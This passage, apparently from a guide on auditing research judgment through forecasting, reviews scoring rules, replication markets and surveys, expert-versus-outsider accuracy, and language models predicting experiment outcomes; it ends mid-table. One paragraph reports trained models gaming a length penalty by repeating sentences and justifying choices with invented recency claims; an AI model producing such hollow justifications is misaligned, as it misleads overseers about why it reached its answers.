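Some questions can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only at the end, such as whether an AI company will adopt the probes within the year. Several platforms used to average a forecaster's score over the days a question was open, and Sempere and Lawsen showed that this can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks into a year-long question and no chance afterwards. If it happens, the question closes and the score averages only those two weeks, but if it doesn't, they are just two of the 52 weeks averaged. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks, even though the honest answer is 10%. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole planned period and scoring any days after an early close as zero. A lead can avoid the problem by scoring one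 forecast per question, made on a fixed date.

The dates of predictions have to be reliable too. Metaculus timestamps every forecast, and a small group can email its predictions to an administrator who keeps them sealed until the results are in. Sealing stops people from rewriting their predictions, but to prevent the trick with the 32 lists, the administrator also has to register every list and publish them all, including those for abandoned projects. Colleagues cannot use sealed forecasts while the work is going on. Opening the list once everyone has answered mostly solves this problem, provided nobody can change an entry afterwards.

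An outside judge should decide what happened and whether a question was too vague to count. The judge can do much of this before the project starts by reading each question and asking what evidence would settle it. The judge would reject "The method will prove useful" as too vague, and the researcher would have to say who will use the method, for what and by when. Judging takes time and money, and people who know enough about probes to judge quickly are likely to be the researcher's friends or rivals. If the question is whether a result passes a threshold on a fixed test set, someone from another team who can run the code is enough.

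## Collecting predictions by survey, group discussion or market

Once the lead has a list of questions and a judge, the lead can collect probabilities by sending everyone a survey, having small groups discuss each question, or setting up a market. Colleagues may simply agree with each other if they hear each other's guesses too early, but if they never hear them, they may miss something that one of them knows.

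Researchers have tried surveys, group discussions and markets most thoroughly for predicting whether published findings in psychology, economics and related fields will replicate. The replications usually have more participants than the original studies, and most projects count a replication as successful if its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%, where the p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.

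### A survey with prizes

In a survey, each person privately gives a probability for each question, and the organiser combines the answers. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey with prizes, run by a team called Replication Markets. Participants received claims in batches of ten and gave the probability that a large replication of each would produce the same result. About 37 people answered each question.

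The four top-ranked forecasters in each batch won $80, $40, $20 and $20. The team wanted to pay the prizes before any replications were finished, so it ranked forecasters by surrogate scoring, which estimates each person's accuracy from other people's forecasts. Because there were only ten questions and only the top places won prizes, the scheme rewarded exaggerated forecasts, as any short tournament does.

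The organiser also has to decide how to combine the answers. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on surveys from four projects, measuring error as the average gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Averaging everyone's probabilities gave an error of 0.42. Rounding each answer to yes or no and taking the share of people who said yes reduced the error to 0.39. This measure does not square the gap, so exaggerating a forecast can improve its score. Because rounding makes forecasts more extreme, some of the improvement may be an artefact of the measure.

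### Discussion in the repliCATS protocol

The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne has people discuss each claim without asking them to agree. Its four steps are investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*).

Each person in a group of about four to seven first reads the claim and the paper alone. They then write down the lowest and highest probabilities of replication they find plausible, followed by their best estimate, along with their reasons. The project asks for the bounds first to get people to think of arguments on both sides, although Fraser and colleagues acknowledge some evidence against that order.

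Next, the members see each other's estimates and reasons, labelled with assumed names, and discuss them in person or by online chat. People can point out a flaw that others missed, or discover that they understood the question differently. Each person then gives a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.

Finally, the organisers combine the second estimates with a formula. They have tried plain averages, formulas that also use facts about the study such as its sample size, and averages that give more weight to people who gave more varied reasons or were more willing to change their minds. A formula prevents a group from settling on an answer just because its members are tired of arguing.

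In an early test, five groups of five people judged 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 84% of the claims. That figure is probably too high, because the results were public and some participants may have known them. Most participants were also psychologists judging psychology papers.

Groups at the project's workshops took just under half an hour per claim, so a group of five would need about 37 person-hours for the fifteen questions about the probes. The protocol also asks for reasons, which people with good research taste often cannot give. But a researcher's probability still counts in full if the only reason they write is "the early plots looked clean".

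### A market with an automated market maker

In a replication market, people trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating should be willing to buy at any price below 0.70, so the organisers read the price as the group's probability. At the end, the organisers convert tokens into money.

A small group may not have a seller whenever someone wants to buy. The projects that Gordon and colleagues studied solved this with an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. It used Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought *y* shares that pay out on yes and *n* shares that pay out on no, the price of a yes share is:

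*price* = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trade costs however much it increases this quantity:

*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

The organiser chooses *b*. With a larger *b*, each purchase moves the price less.

Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has yet traded on whether the probe will work on a second model, so the price is 0.50. A colleague who believes the probability is 70% can raise the price to 0.70 by buying:

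100 × ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 84.7 shares

These cost:

100 × ln(0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 51.1 tokens

The shares cost an average of about 0.60 tokens each, because the price rises as the colleague buys. If the probe works, the shares pay 84.7 tokens and the colleague gains 33.6. If it doesn't, the colleague loses the 51.1 tokens spent. Someone who believes the probe has a 70% chance of working expects to gain about 8.2 tokens from this trade.

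A colleague who believed the probability was only 60% would expect to lose about 0.2 tokens by pushing the price to 0.70. Stopping at 0.60 would give them the largest expected gain, 2.0 tokens. In general, a trader who moves the price once gains *b* times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new to the old probability of the outcome that occurred. The expected gain is largest when the new price equals the trader's belief, so the market works like a proper scoring rule that pays people for improving on the previous forecast. The organiser funds these payments and can lose at most *b* × ln 2 per question if the market starts at 0.50, which is 69.3 tokens here.

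A market may produce a good group forecast, but its main weakness for a research lead is that it shows little about whose judgment was good. A researcher who thinks an outcome is 70% likely and finds the price already at 0.70 has no reason to trade, so their correct belief never enters their track record. Someone with the same belief who arrived an hour earlier, before the price reached 0.70, would have made a profit.

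The early replication markets stayed open for about two weeks and averaged 76 trades per question. About 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour, and 90% came within a week. A small group could probably close its market after a few days without losing much accuracy.

### The early replication markets

Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects in which researchers first answered a survey and then traded in a market on whether findings would replicate. The projects covered 103 findings, of which 49% replicated. If a price of at least 0.50 counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the markets were right about 75 findings, or 73%. The average survey answer was right about 68, or 66%. The difference of seven findings could easily be chance.

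The markets had a clearly smaller average error, 0.384 against 0.423 for the surveys. But this error is again the unsquared gap between prediction and outcome, and the market prices were more extreme than the survey averages.

Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price implied a 63% chance of replication and the average survey forecast was 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The markets' predictions of failure were much more reliable than their predictions of success. Only three of the 31 findings they predicted would fail replicated, while about a third of those they predicted would succeed failed. Some of those failed replications may have missed a real effect, since two of the projects used samples that could miss an effect smaller than the one originally reported.

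Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, wrote in a blog post also called *Predicting replicability* that he thought 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible. He pointed out that forecasters in these one-off markets got no feedback and so could not learn from their mistakes.

### SCORE

The largest test so far is SCORE, short for Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence. The programme began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which wanted faster ways of judging whether research is credible. According to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026), the center, a nonprofit that promotes open research, sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Two teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, collected human forecasts, three others built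 automated forecasters, and independent researchers carried out replications.

Each human team forecast whether the same 3,000 claims would replicate. Fraser and colleagues report that repliCATS took 18 months to do this, with 550 people assessing at least one claim. Gordon had to leave the results of the forecasts out of a 2021 doctoral thesis, *Estimating credibility of science claims*, because the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed the replications. The replication outcomes did not appear until April 2026.

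Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report attempts to replicate findings from 164 of the papers. By the usual standard, 49% of the papers replicated (95% confidence interval 44% to 55%). The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10 in the replications and 0.25 in the original studies.

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success and got success rates from 29% to 75%. Someone who gave every paper a 50% chance of success would look well calibrated under some of these definitions and badly calibrated under others, so the lead has to set the definition before anyone forecasts.

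*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared the human forecasts with the results of 37 high-powered replications, which were large enough to be likely to detect a real effect. Replication Markets classified a median of 73% of the claims correctly (range 68% to 76%), and repliCATS a median of 68% (range 59% to 78%). The center's press release gives 76% and 78%, the figures for the best-performing measures.

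Both teams had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76. The AUC is the probability that the forecasts gave a higher number to a randomly chosen claim that replicated than to a randomly chosen claim that failed, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only discrimination, so forecasts that are all 20 points too high have the same AUC as forecasts without that error.

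With only 37 cases, these results are quite uncertain. The standard error of 73% is:

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 37) ≈ 0.073

The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 59% to 87%. For repliCATS, the same calculation gives 53% to 83%. If about half of the 37 claims replicated, the interval for an AUC of 0.76 is roughly 0.60 to 0.92. The forecasts very probably contain some information, but they could be anywhere from barely useful to very good.

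The two teams' results also differ by only about two claims. If the true accuracies were 73% and 68%, and each method judged a separate set of claims, researchers would need around 1,300 claims per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SCORE therefore gives a lead no strong reason to prefer markets to discussion, or the reverse.

### How much better than one guess for everything?

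Two smaller tests were less encouraging. Marcoci and colleagues report forecasts for 29 replications of early COVID-19 research, made as part of SCORE. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues tested forecasts of whether classic findings about social behaviour and decision-making would replicate, and gave each participant $50 to trade with (*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, 2026).

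The table compares these tests and the four early projects with someone who always gives the same answer and happens to pick the more common outcome.

| Findings | Replications | Replicated | Same answer every time | Survey right | Market right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, published in 2008 | 40 | 38% | 63% | 58% | 70% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Classic and recent psychology | 24 | 46% | 54% | 67% | 75% |
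| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 66% | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| Social behaviour and decision-making | 28 | 57% | 57% | 64% | 64% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, who did not know in advance which outcome would be more common. Still, the markets did much better than giving the same answer for every claim in only two of the six projects. In economics they did no better, and for the COVID-19 preprints they were right about only one more claim.

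Counting right and wrong answers also loses information, because it treats forecasts of 51% and 95% as the same. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.69. The correlation for survey averages was 0.26, with an interval that includes zero. The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24. Someone who knew only that 57% of the findings would replicate, and gave that probability for each one, would have scored 0.245.

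The market's lead over the survey largely disappeared with a proper scoring rule. Chandrashekar and colleagues found some evidence that the market was better on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, but on the Brier score the difference was only 0.02, and its interval included zero. Survey averages and market prices also tend to agree closely, with a correlation of 0.82 in their project and 0.90 in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2025). A survey therefore provides most of the benefit of a market for less work. However, people in these projects usually answered the survey knowing that they would soon trade on the same questions, so they may have prepared more carefully than they would for a survey alone.

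The evidence for discussion is mixed too. In the COVID-19 project, groups of people experienced in judging research were right about 69% of claims before discussing them and 64% afterwards. Groups of undergraduates improved from 59% to 66%. With 29 replications, either change could be due to chance. The groups communicated by online chat, often at different times, which may work less well than talking in person.

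### Machine forecasters

SCORE had three automated systems for forecasting replications. One ran a market in which all the traders were bots, and the others, MACROSCORE and A+, analysed the papers in different ways. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems roughly matched the spread of human judgments but failed to distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not. An AI system that could do this well would let a lead get a second opinion on every question with almost no effort.

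The systems had learned mainly to predict what human experts would say, because few replication results were available for training. Any attempt to automate research taste by imitating people carries this risk, since a system can produce numbers that look like an expert's without giving the high ones to the claims that deserve them.

Earlier successes with machine learning may also have been less impressive than they looked. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023) found duplicate papers in the training data for one well-known model. The model's predictions also correlated with features, such as writing style, that do not cause a finding to replicate.

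The Center for Open Science then invited anyone to predict replication results in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). In the first round, ten teams forecast whether 132 claims from SCORE would replicate. They received hundreds of earlier replication results for training, and a description of each new claim with its effect size and p-value where available. They could use any automated method, including large language models. No team beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%.

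The teams could train on those results before the second round, which had 130 new claims. This time all 15 teams beat 0.25 with their best entry. According to the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* (2026), the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the share of correct classifications from 51% to 63%. The best entries roughly matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

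The third round used 41 claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science examined how well the forecasts separated strong claims from weak ones:

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Highest-rated fifth that replicated | Lowest-rated fifth that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the lowest-rated fifth | |
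| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The systems still ranked the claims fairly well in the third round, but their probabilities were too high. About 52% and 55% of claims had replicated in the earlier rounds, compared with 46% in the third, and the teams may have expected the old rate to continue. A researcher who moves to a new field could make the same mistake, still knowing which ideas are better but misjudging how often ideas work.

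Beating 0.25 is easy. In the second round, someone who knew only that 55% of the claims would replicate could have scored 0.2475 by giving every claim a 55% chance. The organisers also compared each team's best entry, which makes the teams look somewhat better than they are. The center wants to see systems consistently score below 0.20 before anyone relies on them. The last round opened in April 2026, so newer AI models may already do better.

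Researchers have also tried hybrid markets, in which people trade alongside algorithms. In one trial, the algorithms had trained on the outcomes of 400 replications and on expert judgments. The organisers had only twelve new replications to test the market on, far too few to tell whether people and algorithms forecast better together than separately.

### From a crowd to one researcher

The forecasters in all these tests judged other people's finished studies, with the paper, the sample size and usually the p-value in front of them. But the researcher in the probes project has to choose what to start before any such results exist.

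Forecasters did much worse when they had no original result to work from. Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, asked 39 people to forecast 22 new tests in social science and found little evidence that they could. Marcoci and colleagues report that the survey and the market in that project were each 50% accurate. The sample was small and the tests used unfamiliar statistics, so this does not show that new results are unpredictable. But the 73% success rate with replications does not indicate how well people can predict new experiments.

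A crowd's accuracy is also weak evidence of its members' skill. Averaging cancels errors that people do not share, so a group can forecast well even if nobody in it has much skill. A research lead who wants to know whether to trust one person's taste needs many settled forecasts from that person, but most of these projects report only the combined result.

Replication is also a limited measure of good research. Fraser and colleagues give the example of a study whose two variables partly measure the same thing. Anyone who repeats it will find the same relationship, but the result provides little evidence about the theory the study was meant to test. Gordon's thesis examined outcomes a little closer to the value of research, and found that forecasters could predict whether COVID-19 preprints would appear in a journal within a year and how many citations they would get. But the manuscripts already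 existed, and citations partly measure what other researchers find fashionable.

A private survey is the sensible starting point for a small research group because it takes little effort to run, forecasts about as well as a market, and records a probability from every person on every question. The lead can then hold a discussion about the few questions that might change a decision, such as whether the probe will work on a second model, and collect a second private estimate afterwards. The first estimates should count towards each person's track record, because a researcher's second estimate may reflect more of a colleague's judgment than their own. The second estimates can still inform the decision, and comparing the two sets over time would show whether discussion helps the group.

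## Comparing experts with outsiders, simple rules and AI models

The researcher with the probes might end the year with a better Brier score than the base rates. But if a doctoral student from another field would have scored just as well on those questions, the researcher's feel for probes added nothing. So the lead also needs to know how other people, simple rules and AI models would have scored.

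Researchers have made these comparisons for experiments in social science and, more recently, in AI. Specialists usually did worse than their reputations would suggest.

### Experts and outsiders in one large experiment

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) makes the most detailed comparison. DellaVigna and Pope ran an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people scored points by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. The experiment's 18 versions differed by about one paragraph of instructions. In some versions, people's points earned money for themselves, and in others they earned money for charity or people heard how other participants had done. Each version had about 550 participants, enough to measure its effect precisely.

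DellaVigna and Pope asked 314 economists and psychologists to predict how many points people would score in different versions of a task, and 208 answered in full. These experts saw the results of three versions and predicted the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope also collected the same predictions from 147 doctoral students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers from the same pool as the participants.

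The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by about 5% of the average score. Individual experts missed by 8%, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. Averaging just five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than using one expert's, which is a reason for a research lead not to rely on a single person's taste.

Experts with stronger credentials did not make more accurate forecasts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. Having published on the subject of a particular version made no difference to accuracy. The experts nevertheless predicted that their most cited colleagues would do best.

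Whether experts predict better than outsiders depends on how one measures accuracy. Undergraduates missed the scores by somewhat more than the experts did, business students by clearly more, and online workers by much more. But all three groups ranked the versions as well as the experts did. The typical individual in any group had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the results, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. The online workers' combined ranking reached 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts. The outsiders had misjudged how hard people would work in general, which made all their score forecasts less accurate without changing the order in which they ranked the versions.

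A lead choosing between projects mostly needs to rank them correctly, so this result is worrying for experts. It may not apply to technical research, though, because the online workers were predicting what people like themselves would do for money or praise, and few outsiders have comparable intuition about how a language model works internally.

Outsiders can also do badly on questions about people. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate about both average outcomes and treatment effects. Paying them for accuracy or giving them a sensible number to start from helped about as much as having a university education. DellaVigna and Pope's outsiders had started from three real results, which may partly explain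 why they did so well. A fair comparison therefore requires giving outsiders the same briefing as the specialists.

### A hundred projects on one platform

One experiment may be unusual, so a larger collection is more informative. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results by the time of the analysis. According to the platform, more than 4,700 people took part.

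Forecasters expected larger effects than the experiments found, but their average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but those who worked in the field of the experiment were no more accurate than other academics. A panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly did better, but other repeat forecasters did not, so practice alone doesn't seem to improve accuracy.

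People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. According to a comment that DellaVigna (2025) reposted on Bluesky, this was because a subset of forecasters were persistently overconfident. In the key-pressing experiment, by contrast, confident students and online workers predicted the scores more accurately, but they were no better at ranking the versions. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* describes a programme that had no effect. Forecasters were too optimistic about it, and self-described experts were especially unwilling to change their minds when they heard evidence that it didn't work.

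The evidence on specialist knowledge is more mixed. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that in the Forecasting Collaborative, where teams of social scientists made forecasts in several subject areas, teams that had published on a topic were more accurate about it. More confident teams were not more accurate there either. A lead should probably give some weight to a researcher's publications on probes and almost none to how sure the researcher sounds.

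DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well too, which is the most useful finding for anyone who wants to keep track records. They also identified a group of "superforecasters" who did so consistently. DellaVigna and Pope had found the same pattern within their experiment, but it was much stronger among non-experts. When a non-expert's forecast of one version was 100 points more accurate, their other forecasts were about 30 points more accurate on average, compared with only 9 points for experts. DellaVigna and Pope attribute this difference to non-experts varying more in ability. If researchers in one group are all fairly good, it may be hard to tell from a few past forecasts which of them is best.

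In a revised version of their paper, DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking optimistic forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records. If a researcher's predicted improvements have averaged 10 percentage points and the actual improvements have averaged 4, a lead can shrink the next prediction by multiplying it by 0.4. This corrects the researcher's optimism without changing how they rank their ideas.

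### Rules that expect nothing to work

Overly optimistic experts can predict less accurately than a rule that requires no knowledge. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reanalysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists had predicted experimental results. For three of the studies, it compared the scientists' predictions with the prediction that every treatment would have exactly zero effect. The table shows average squared errors, so lower is better.

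| What the scientists predicted | Average prediction | Average result | Scientists' error | Error of always saying zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits a week from 53 ways of encouraging exercise | 2.5 | about 0.2 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from 22 text-message campaigns | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Percentage-point change in behaviour in 126 trials of small policy changes | 4.98 | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

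Average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around it. In the gym study, the scientists overestimated by 2.32 visits on average. The square of that is 5.4, so shared optimism accounts for about 90% of their squared error. In the vaccination study, the average overestimate was 2.41, and its square, 5.8, is only about 9% of the total of 64.24. The rest is variance, because the scientists disagreed widely or misjudged particular messages. A research lead can correct shared optimism by shrinking everyone's forecasts, but has to average several people's forecasts to reduce the variance.

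In the study of policy trials, scientists who had run more than five such trials overestimated by 2.2 percentage points, 1.44 points less than those who had run none. The difference was not statistically significant.

Bowen also went back to DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment. For his rule, he drew straight lines between the three results that the experts had seen and assumed that people care only about how much they are paid. The experts' average squared error was 49,884 and the rule's was 49,865. A second version, in which he assumed that people work as hard for charity as for themselves, had an error of 34,639, though this advantage could be due to chance. Bowen scored the experts one at a time, whereas the average of mostly the same forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. The experts knew something as a group, but a lead would have done about as well using the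 first rule as asking one of them.

In the fifth study, 76 psychologists predicted whether published findings would replicate. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always predicting 50%.

A gym can use forecasts that are badly wrong about the size of the effects to choose which of the 53 programmes to try, provided they get the order right, whereas a rule that always predicts zero ranks all the programmes equally.

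*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many came back. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with $13 and 66% of those with $94. The actual figures were 39%, 57% and 66%. Evans and colleagues collected 104 papers with forecasts of this kind and tested how often the forecasts identified the better of two policies. Only some ways of combining people's forecasts beat random guessing.

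### Picking the better of two AI research ideas

Evidence from AI research is more relevant to the researcher with the probes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from conference papers. For each pair, a single paper reported both methods' results on at least three standard tests. The task was to read descriptions of the two methods, without the results, and say which had won on more of the tests.

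Wen and colleagues had 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, judge 45 pairs, a subset of the full test that the paper calls challenging. Five researchers judged each pair on a topic they knew, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, the score was 27 pairs, or 60.0%. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up older papers, got 29 right, or 64.4%. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, the model was right 77% of the time.

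Forty-five pairs are too few to show that AI researchers have no taste and that the model does. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 34% to 64% for the majority vote and from about 50% to 78% for the model. If the model and the majority made their mistakes independently, they would have disagreed on about 23 pairs, with the model right on 15 and the majority on 8. Two equally good forecasters would split at least that unevenly about 21% of the time. The results make it unlikely that experts can reliably pick winners among pairs this hard, but they don't settle whether experts are somewhat better than chance or how they would do on easier pairs.

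The best researchers scored 60%, but this is weaker evidence of skill than it seems because Wen and colleagues chose them after seeing the answers. If five people guessed by tossing coins for nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. Real researchers tend to agree with each other more than coins do, which lowers that figure, but the 60% is still no evidence that any of them was exceptionally skilled.

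The scoring was also stricter for the model. Wen and colleagues asked it each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25% under this rule, while a person guessing once per question would score 50%. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, but it could reflect some real knowledge that disappeared when the order changed.

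The model might also have learned patterns in published papers that don't apply to new ideas. Wen and colleagues tested for several shortcuts, such as preferring the newer or longer idea, and found that the model relied on them only slightly. They then tested it on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. It got 21 right, or 63.6%, with an interval from 47% to 80%. The lead would also want to know the score from always betting against the new idea on this test.

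### Learning from outcomes without learning reasons

When Wen and colleagues trained the model only on which idea had won, its accuracy rose from 51% to 77%. When they instead trained it to write out an argument before answering, using its own arguments that had led to correct answers as examples, its accuracy fell to 48%.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found the same pattern with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public league tables. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, on outcomes alone, and it picked the winner 77.1% of the time. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no such training, scored 61.1%. Random guessing would again score 25%. When they trained the small model to imitate explanations they had extracted from the papers, it scored only 37.5%.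 Rewarding it afterwards for correct answers raised its score to about 71%.

Some of the reasons the models learned to write were worthless. One model gradually stopped giving reasons, and when Mule and colleagues penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before giving its verdict. Another justified its choices by saying one idea was more recent, even when neither description had a date. These models still picked the winner about 70% of the time.

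This fits the idea that a machine, at least, can judge research well without good reasons, but it doesn't show that reasons are useless. Wen and colleagues' arguments came from a model that could barely do the task, and Mule and colleagues had extracted explanations for only 170 pairs. The researcher's partial reasons for believing in the probes could be much better than either.

The 77.1% probably also overstates how well the small model would predict future work, because Mule and colleagues drew their training and test ideas from the same years. The best version of the model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test. It scored 49% on recent results from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, only slightly better than GPT-5's 46%. A model trained to predict which language-processing ideas work better may be poor at predicting results about probes.

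### Newer models and the value of old results

Newer models can predict experimental results fairly well without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five of them on 269 proposed changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. Each model read the program, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or get worse for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49 with the results, where 1 means that predictions and results lie on a straight line and 0 means that they are unrelated.

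The 82% is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. AI models had also written the proposals, and Bansal and colleagues had told these models to aim for an improvement in half the cases and a worse score in the other half. Someone who knew only each proposal's aim, and predicted that it would be achieved, would have been right about 74% of the time. Kimi K3, the weakest of the five forecasters, was right 69% of the time.

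Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes, since a result of 2 units corresponded to a prediction of only about 1.2 from Opus 5.5. But this comparison starts from the result, which a lead doesn't have when reading a forecast. Even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would seem too timid by this measure, because some of every large change is a surprise. Starting from the prediction gives the opposite answer. The slope of the results against the predictions is *R*² divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report:

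0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change was therefore about 0.8 units on average. For the other four models, it was between 0.6 and 0.75 units. Their forecasts need to be scaled down, as the social scientists' did.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much seeing earlier results helps a model predict new ones. They collected 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models from nine research projects. For five of the projects, they asked Claude Opus 5 to rank experiments it hadn't seen. Its average rank correlation with the results rose from 0.51 without any records to 0.77 with records of earlier experiments from the same project.

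Wang and colleagues also gave the records to two old statistical methods. One predicts that an experiment will turn out like the most similar past experiments, and the other fits a weighted sum of the experiment's features. Their average correlations were 0.56 and 0.60, higher than the language model's without the records but lower than the language model's with them. When the records came only from other projects, the simple methods' correlations fell to 0.36 and 0.25, while the language model's was 0.73.

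In one case, a proposed change to a project called Nanochat used a variant of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model during training. Similar changes had helped elsewhere, so the method based on similar experiments predicted an improvement. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse, as the language model had predicted.

Access to records mattered more than the choice of model when Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models in one project. The worst model with records beat the best model without them. This complicates any comparison between a researcher and an outsider, because a researcher who has seen three years of the group's results should beat a newcomer who hasn't, and may do so without any special taste. The lead can find out whether the researcher has more than a good memory by giving a model the same records.

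### How ratings changed once people had tried the ideas

Most of these tests concern small changes or finished methods. Choosing a year's work is closer to judging a proposal. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts do that, using 43 research ideas that experts had already rated as written proposals. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the other 24. Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then rated the results without knowing whether a person or the AI had come up with each idea. All the ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 10.

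| Rating | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Experts clearly preferred the AI's ideas to the human ideas when they read them as proposals. After the projects were carried out, they rated the AI's ideas lower on all four measures, though with so few projects these differences could be due to chance. Ratings fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. Anyone who had used the first ratings to choose which projects to fund would have favoured the wrong group, or at best gained nothing.

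The correlation between an idea's ratings before and after the work was weak in most cases, so experts could not predict which ideas would turn out well, even though the average ratings for human ideas stayed steady. Among the AI's ideas, those that looked more exciting before the work tended to look less exciting afterwards.

Some of this weakness comes from the ratings. Different people rated the ideas and the results, each project had only four or five reviews at the end, and reviewers often disagree. Noise in the final ratings would make the idea ratings look less predictive than they were. The final ratings are also opinions, so an idea could have been better than its reviewers thought. Still, a research lead deciding which proposals to fund usually has nothing better than idea ratings like these, and here they predicted the final ratings poorly.

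### Which baselines to include

An audit of a group's predictions should put several other forecasts beside each researcher's, on exactly the same questions. For the probes, the lead could use these:

| Baseline | How to produce it | What it means if the researcher does no better |
|---|---|---|
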